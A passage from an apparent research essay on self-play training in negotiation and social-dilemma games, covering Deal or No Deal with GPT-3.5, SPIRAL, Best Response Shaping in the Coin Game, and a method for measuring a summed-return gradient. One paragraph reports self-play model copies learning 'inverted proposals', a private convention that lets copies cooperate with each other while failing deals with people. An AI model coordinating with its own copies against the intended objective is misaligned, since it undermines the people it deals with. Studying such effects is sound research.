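Most of the gain in the other two versions came from reaching agreements more often. Before training, 6.8% of self-play games ended in an agreement. After training, 91.0% did with shared rewards and 96.4% with own-score rewards. In the own-score version, each player averaged about 6 points per agreement both before and after training. Liao and colleagues also conclude that the model learned to follow the rules and complete the game rather than to negotiate better.

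Under strict competition, players have no such reason to agree. A player can guarantee a reward of at least 0 by asking for every item, since the lists then match only if the other player asks for nothing. Never reaching a deal is therefore optimal play in this version. In preliminary tests, the trained model failed to reach agreement with people in about 95% of games, which would be very poor play in the other two versions but is consistent with optimal play here.

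The filter was also different, because strict competition produced too few dialogues with positive scores. Liao and colleagues therefore also kept dialogues that scored 0 in games that ended in agreement. A game without agreement then contributed no dialogues to the training data, an agreement that favoured one player contributed one, and an even agreement contributed two. Since the model learned to imitate the dialogues that were kept, the filter pushed it towards agreement in both seats, which the zero-sum rewards did not.

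Agreements in self-play did become more common, through what Liao and colleagues call inverted proposals, in which each copy submitted the items that the other player was supposed to get. Suppose two copies agree that A takes two of three books and B takes one. A then submits one book and B submits two, which still adds up to three. If B is a person who submits one book as agreed, the total is only two and the deal fails. The two copies had in effect learned to cooperate in a zero-sum game, probably because of the filter.

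The comparison between λ = 1 and λ = 0 is more reliable because both versions used the original filter. That filter compares each score with the average, so the larger rewards at λ = 1 don't affect the filtering by themselves. With shared rewards (λ = 1), where the common part had more weight, dialogues grew longer and the players often told each other their exact private values. Dialogues became shorter when each player was rewarded only for its own score (λ = 0).

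GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. The later SPIRAL work provides a partial check. Liu and colleagues used a policy gradient to train one model only on a zero-sum trading game, and its win rate in that game against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 15.6% to 39.1%. Strict competition can therefore improve a model's play against outside opponents in a negotiation game. But the game, model and training method all differ from those in the GPT-3.5 experiment. A closer test would repeat Deal or No Deal with a policy gradient and treat all three versions alike.

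### Adding the summed gradient in the Coin Game

Aghajohari and colleagues tested the summed gradient more directly, by adding it to training and then removing it. In the Coin Game, two players move around a 3 × 3 grid and collect coins, each of which matches one player's colour. A player gains from any coin, but when it takes one of the other player's colour, the other player loses more than the taker gains. The players' total reward is therefore highest when each collects only its own colour, which gives them a joint objective.

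Best Response Shaping trains the agent in two ways. First, the agent plays against a "detective", a second network that learns to maximize its own reward against the agent's policy. The agent learns to behave so that cooperation is the detective's best response. Second, the agent plays itself and follows the gradient of J1(θ, θ), which in a symmetric game is half the gradient of S.

Agents trained with both parts averaged 0.33 when they played themselves, compared with the 0.34 that two players who always cooperate would get. POLA, an earlier method, reached 0.23. Without the self-play part, agents didn't cooperate with themselves and took advantage of opponents who always cooperated.

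In the six-round prisoner's dilemma, the agent trained with self-play learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two copies of this agent get −6 each. The agent trained without self-play learned to defect first and then copy, so two copies of it defect in all six rounds and get −12 each.

Self-play alone doesn't produce tit-for-tat. Aghajohari and colleagues note that training only on a shared reward leads to constant cooperation, which others can exploit. The detective gives the agent a reason to retaliate. In Coin Game matches against POLA agents, when the agent cooperated and its opponent defected, the agent cooperated on the next turn only 16% of the time.

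The Coin Game comparison is limited because it has only three training runs per version, and because the agents without self-play also had a higher learning rate (0.001 instead of 0.0003) and trained with a larger store of past agents. For the prisoner's dilemma, Aghajohari and colleagues ran each version ten times and used the same learning rate for both.

The paper's Corollary D.3 implies that the self-play part would have no effect in a symmetric zero-sum game. One could test this in the Coin Game by subtracting the other player's reward from each player's own, which makes the game zero-sum. Runs with and without the self-play part should then give the same results, apart from sampling noise.

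A joint objective won't always make such a visible difference, as the small effect of Language Self-Play's quality score on an untrained model showed.

### Measuring the gradient directly

These experiments show the summed gradient's effects on scores and behaviour. SPIRAL logs the length of the gradient used in the training update, which can be large even when the gradient of S is zero.

Measuring the gradient of S itself would take one more calculation on games that a training program already knows how to play. Li and colleagues' tests on frozen checkpoints provide a model for this. The procedure could be:

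1. Freeze a checkpoint and let it play itself under the training settings, without updating it.
2. For each game, record both returns after all bonuses and penalties, and compute the log-probability gradients s1 and s2 of the two seats' actions.
3. Multiply s1 + s2 by R1 + R2 − c, where c is the average summed return in an earlier batch. The mean over all games estimates the gradient of S.
4. Split the games into two halves, take the mean for each half, and compute the dot product of the two means. This estimates the squared length of the gradient.
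5. Calculate the own-return update g from the same games in the same way, and compare the two lengths.

Step 4 is necessary because noise gives any average of sampled gradients some length, even if the true gradient is zero. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it contributes nothing to their dot product on average.

Subtracting c in step 3 also greatly reduces the number of games needed. In High/Low with a reward of 0.6 to each seat for a tie, the slope of S with respect to θ is 0.0375 at p = 0.75. With c subtracted, the estimate from a single game has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so 100 games are plenty. Without it, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the same precision takes roughly 300 times as many games. A language model would need far more games in either case, because its gradient has billions of entries.

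The measurement also needs a check that it can detect a joint objective. One can reuse the same games and add 0.1 to both returns after every draw. If some games are drawn and the network can affect how often, the estimate should differ from zero. If it doesn't, the program has a mistake or there are too few games.

For SPIRAL, the records from step 2 should make it unnecessary to compute a gradient. If R1 + R2 is zero in every game, every term in step 3 is also zero. In GameSmith, the estimated gradient should point towards shorter responses and become zero once the model stops exceeding the length limit.
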